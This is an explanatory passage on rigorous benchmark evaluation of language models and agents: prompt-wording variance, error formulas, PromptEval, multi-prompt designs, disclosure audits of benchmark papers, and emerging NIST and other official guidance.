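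A useful count of failures needs at least four categories: no answer, an answer the parser couldn't read, a run that hit a limit, and a readable but wrong answer. Zhu and colleagues want all benchmarks to share one list of failure types, because their current lists differ. τ-bench has categories such as "Wrong Argument", while AgentBench, a collection of eight agent environments, has "Invalid Format" and "Context Limit Exceeded".

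Someone then has to read a sample of transcripts from every model, including successful runs, since a parser can also give credit by mistake. If a sample of 30 failed runs contains no correct answers that the parser missed, the parser could still be missing them in up to about 10% of all failed runs. With no misses in a sample of 60, that limit falls to about 5%. NAAIMES suggests using language models to scan the remaining transcripts, after checking the scanner's verdicts against human labels.

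Evaluators should regrade every model's saved responses if they find a fault in the parser, and run every model again if the fault is in the prompt. Correcting either fault for only one model would bring back the bias that the shared setup was meant to remove.

The last step before reporting is to run the models again with paraphrased prompts. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) urges evaluators to report how scores change under rewording, along with results from repeated runs. Messing says the paraphrases should keep the task, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring method the same. A prompt that adds "think step by step" or switches to JSON tests a different condition, and averaging it with the others would hide its effect.

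### Why more tasks can't replace more prompts

Each extra prompt costs money, so an evaluator may prefer to spend it on more tasks. Messing's formula shows when that fails. Leaving out the terms for graders and temperature, the variance of a model's average score is roughly:

Var(score) ≈ σ²(prompt) / V + σ²(task) / N + smaller terms

Here *V* is the number of prompts and *N* is the number of tasks. σ(prompt) is the standard deviation of the model's score across prompts, and σ(task) measures how much tasks differ in difficulty. The smaller terms cover two other sources of variation. Some prompts suit some tasks better than others, an effect that shrinks as N × V grows, and scores vary randomly between runs, an effect that shrinks as the total number of runs grows.

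*N* doesn't appear under the first term, so adding tasks leaves it unchanged. Suppose that σ(prompt) is 3 points. One prompt contributes an error of 3 points however many tasks there are, while nine prompts contribute 3/√9, or 1 point. With a σ(task) of 45 points, which is typical when a model solves about 70% of tasks, the total standard error is:

| Tasks | One prompt | Nine prompts |
|---|---|---|
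| 200 | 4.4 points | 3.3 points |
| 2,000 | 3.2 points | 1.4 points |
| Unlimited | 3.0 points | 1.0 point |

An evaluator who uses only one prompt gains almost nothing by adding tasks beyond 2,000. The usual error bar is misleading here because it counts only the variation between tasks. It keeps shrinking as tasks are added, even though it applies only to the score for that one prompt.

For the gap between two models run on the same prompts and tasks, only the interactions with the model remain:

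Var(gap) ≈ 2 × [σ²(model × prompt) / V + σ²(model × task) / N + smaller terms]

The formula includes a factor of two because each model interacts with the prompts in its own way. Anand derives the equivalent formula for language models that grade answers, with graders in place of prompts, and measures the effect. On MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks, two graders with 30 questions were as reliable as one grader with 77. One grader could not reach a slightly higher standard of reliability with any number of questions.

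Messing applied the approach to agents, using 22,198 runs of 17 models in six harnesses on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The interaction between model and harness had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. When two models are compared in a single harness, this interaction alone gives the gap between their scores a standard error of √2 × 3.5, or about 5 points, and a 95% margin of nearly 10. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take 11 harnesses. The leaderboard's published intervals separate four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models, but the intervals overlap for all 16 pairs once they include the harness effect.

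These figures overstate the effect of wording, since the harnesses also differ in tools and control loops. The extra uncertainty belongs only in a general claim such as "model A is the better command-line agent", which readers will take to cover other harnesses too. A company that will use just one harness wants to know which model does better in it, so the interaction between model and harness is part of what it needs to measure.

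The effect of prompts varies between benchmarks, and published estimates of it are easy to misread because they measure different things. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reports that changes such as typos, extra spaces and paraphrases account for up to half of the variance in a model's results, far more than Messing's 2.7%. But the *Brittlebench* figure counts every answer that flips between right and wrong, and many flips cancel out in the average. It also includes random variation, because each version was run only once. Messing's figure is therefore more relevant to the error in an average score. Flips that don't cancel can still change the order of models, and in *Brittlebench* a single type of change altered the ranking in 63% of cases.

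The first few extra prompts help most. Because the error falls with the square root of the number of prompts, using four prompts instead of one halves it, but halving it again takes 16. *The Mighty ToRR* (2025), a benchmark for reasoning about tables, found that rankings became more consistent as it added prompts, with the largest gain between about two and eight prompts.

### Many prompts for the price of a few

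An evaluator can test nine prompts without extra runs by dividing the tasks among them. With 2,000 tasks, each prompt gets about 222, and each model still attempts every task once. By the formula above, the standard error falls from 3.2 points to about 1.4, ignoring the smaller terms. Both models must get the same prompt on the same task, or the shared effects won't cancel. However, 222 tasks give only a rough score for any single prompt.

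Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, turned this idea into a method called PromptEval. It estimates how a model would score on each of many prompts after testing only a small part of the combinations. A sampling rule picks a prompt with the fewest tests so far, then a question that few other prompts have covered. The method then fits a model borrowed from educational testing:

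P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

θ describes how well the prompt works and β how hard the question is. If they are equal, the chance of a correct answer is 50%, and if θ is higher by 1, it is 73%. A prompt tested mostly on hard questions therefore doesn't look worse than one tested on easy ones. More elaborate versions also use features of the prompt's text, so that results for one prompt inform the estimates for similar ones.

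On MMLU, PromptEval accurately estimated the distribution of scores across 100 prompts using only as many model calls as two single-prompt evaluations. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest reading the median as typical performance, the 95th percentile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5th as what an inexperienced user might get. Estimating the median took few calls, but estimating the extremes took more, so the method is less dependable for claims about a model's best prompt.

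The method may be less reliable for agents because its basic formula assumes that a better prompt improves the odds equally on every question, whereas a planning instruction may help on long tasks and hurt performance on short ones. Maia Polo and colleagues also tested the method on short questions and open models, not on agent runs. The choice of prompts also remains open, and results from a hundred variants that differ only in punctuation are weak evidence of how a model handles a different explanation of the task.

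Messing's later method starts with a small pilot to find where the variance comes from, then spends the remaining budget there. On a 200-question sample of MMLU, it added questions until none were left and then switched to new prompts. With larger budgets, its error was about half that of a plan that used only one prompt. Running every question three times with the same prompt was the worst plan, with 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of Messing's method.

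Repeating a run helps only with random variation. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found that differences between tasks accounted for 59% to 95% of the variance in several models' results on a coding benchmark. Even unlimited repeats would therefore cut the standard error by only 23% in the best case and under 3% in the worst. Repeats are still worthwhile for learning whether an agent succeeds consistently, which is why Princeton runs each task five times.

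### What benchmark papers leave out

*What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) began with two reports that gave the same model SWE-bench Verified scores about ten points apart. The reports used different harnesses, and the official one had changed versions in the meantime. After an afternoon of reading, Moghadasi and Ghaderi still couldn't decide which report to cite.

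They then examined the papers and code repositories that introduced eight agent benchmarks, including GAIA and SWE-bench, and four older benchmarks without agents, such as MMLU. Each paper got 1, 0.5 or 0 in five fields:

| Field | What full marks require | Agent benchmarks | Older benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark identity | Version, tasks used and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness | Version, system prompt, tools, stopping rule and exact software environment | 0.44 | Not applicable |
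| Inference settings | Sampling method and attempts per task | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | Tokens, money or time | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Failures | Named types, with counts linked to tasks | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| **Average** | | **0.38** | **0.66** |

AgentBench scored highest among the agent papers (0.70), partly because it gives counts for each type of failure. GAIA and SWE-bench scored 0.20. No agent paper reported what its runs cost, and none identified its software environment by a digest, a code computed from the software that changes whenever the software does. Most that named an environment used a label, which its owner can later attach to different software.

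In Moghadasi and Ghaderi's scores, the gap between agent benchmarks and older ones comes from benchmark identity, cost and failures. They suggest that the harness field, which the older benchmarks don't have, pulls the agent average down, but without that field the average would be 0.36, slightly lower than with it.

The audit is a pilot in which one person scored each paper once. With eight agent papers, changing one paper's score by half a mark changes a field's average by 0.06. The audit covers the papers that introduced the benchmarks, not the later reports that compare new models on them. The scores also don't show how many papers print their prompts, because the system prompt is one of several items in the harness field. GAIA, for example, prints its prompt in full but gets only half marks in that field.

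Anand audited 628 papers and found that fewer than one in four stated whether the evaluation was run more than once.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi propose that the harness write a small file after every run, recording the benchmark version, tools, limits, settings, date, cost and failures. This is a good idea, because nobody has to remember the details months later. The date matters because a provider can point the same model name at a new version without notice. But their template has some gaps for comparisons that depend on prompts:

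- It stores a hash of the system prompt, a short code that shows whether two prompts are identical but not what they say. Readers need the full text, including any addendum.
- It lists tools by name, although a tool's description can contain a hint.
- It has no entry for the parser and no failure type for unreadable answers.

A report should include those items and each model's result on every task. Readers can then run a paired test, which they can't do with only the two models' overall percentages, and can regrade the answers if someone later finds a fault in the grader.

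### Official guidance and numbered specifications

Government bodies have begun to recommend similar practices. On January 30, 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced AI 800-2, a draft guide to choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results, and invited comments until March 31. According to a comment from Princeton researchers, the draft recommends documenting the settings, publishing results for individual tasks as well as totals, and releasing transcripts. It also includes a caveat that a statistical analysis may leave out the effect of prompt format. The Princeton researchers recommended measuring that effect by rewording the prompts. A second NIST report, AI 800-3, presents statistical models for estimating uncertainty and applies them to 22 language models and three benchmarks.

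NAAIMES's July 2026 guidance says that grading must be the same for every model, but that how far to standardise prompts depends on whether the evaluator wants to compare models or estimate what each one can do. Agents are formally outside its scope, though it says many of the practices apply to them. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* sets a lower minimum: the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, and the limits on interpretation, including uncertainty. An evaluator could meet that minimum by describing the prompt only in general terms, which wouldn't be enough for anyone to repeat the run.

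Zhu and colleagues go further and propose publishing the specification for their common harness in numbered releases. Every score would carry its release number, and nobody would compare scores directly across releases. MLPerf, a set of tests for computer hardware, handles its updates this way. Changes would go through public proposals and comment periods, and each would have to address a documented problem with the evaluation.

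The rule against comparing scores across benchmark releases is sound, but it means that progress can't be tracked from one release to the next until someone retests the older models, and companies may already have withdrawn some of them. Running a few models under both releases would show the average shift in scores. It wouldn't give an exact conversion for the other models, because the new prompt may suit some models better than the old one did.

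Zhu and colleagues also allow an exception that seems too generous. They would treat scores from custom harnesses as directly comparable if the harnesses share the same model interface, tool handling and memory format. Two harnesses could meet those conditions with prompts as different as the 200-word and 2,000-word prompts in Zhu and colleagues' own example.

### Cost, secrecy and training to the prompt

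A full run on a large agent benchmark costs thousands of dollars per model, according to Moghadasi and Ghaderi. Careful design can limit the expense of extra runs. In a test of safety ratings, Messing estimated that using three prompts and three graders instead of one of each would cost nine times as much and cut the standard error by 49%. A design at 120 times the cost would have cut it by only another 5%. The graders accounted for most of that gain, so an agent benchmark with an exact answer key might benefit less. An evaluator who can't afford extra runs can still spread several prompts across the tasks, count format failures and publish the prompts.

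Evaluators need to keep test questions out of training data, which limits what they can publish. They can still publish the system prompt, tools and parser while keeping the tasks private. Defense One (2026) describes a voluntary NIST programme, AITE, that tests developers' models on unseen data with common metrics and scoring. The programme starts with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. Transcripts are harder to publish because they contain the tasks. An evaluator could publish transcripts for a few tasks that it then retires, and let outside reviewers inspect the rest in confidence.

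Another problem with a fixed public prompt is that developers can train or tune their models on it, even if they never see the tasks. NAAIMES warns that models trained on a benchmark's format may score higher than they would on unfamiliar material. Developers can also tune without training, by choosing the best-scoring of several versions. Messing cites Meta, which tried 27 private versions of Llama 4 on a public leaderboard before launch and published only the best result. If the scores of 27 equally good versions differ only by noise with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best score will be about 6 points too high on average.

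An evaluator can check whether scores depend on the wording of a public prompt by also testing models with paraphrases kept private until after the test. Suppose model A scores 70% with the public prompt and 64% with new paraphrases, while model B scores 68% and 67%. A leads by two points with the public prompt but trails by three with the paraphrases. A's developer may have trained on the prompt, or the prompt's wording may resemble other text in A's training data. Either way, A's public score is a poor guide to its performance with other wording. The evaluator can publish the paraphrases afterwards and write new ones for the next round, keeping the public prompt as a fixed reference.
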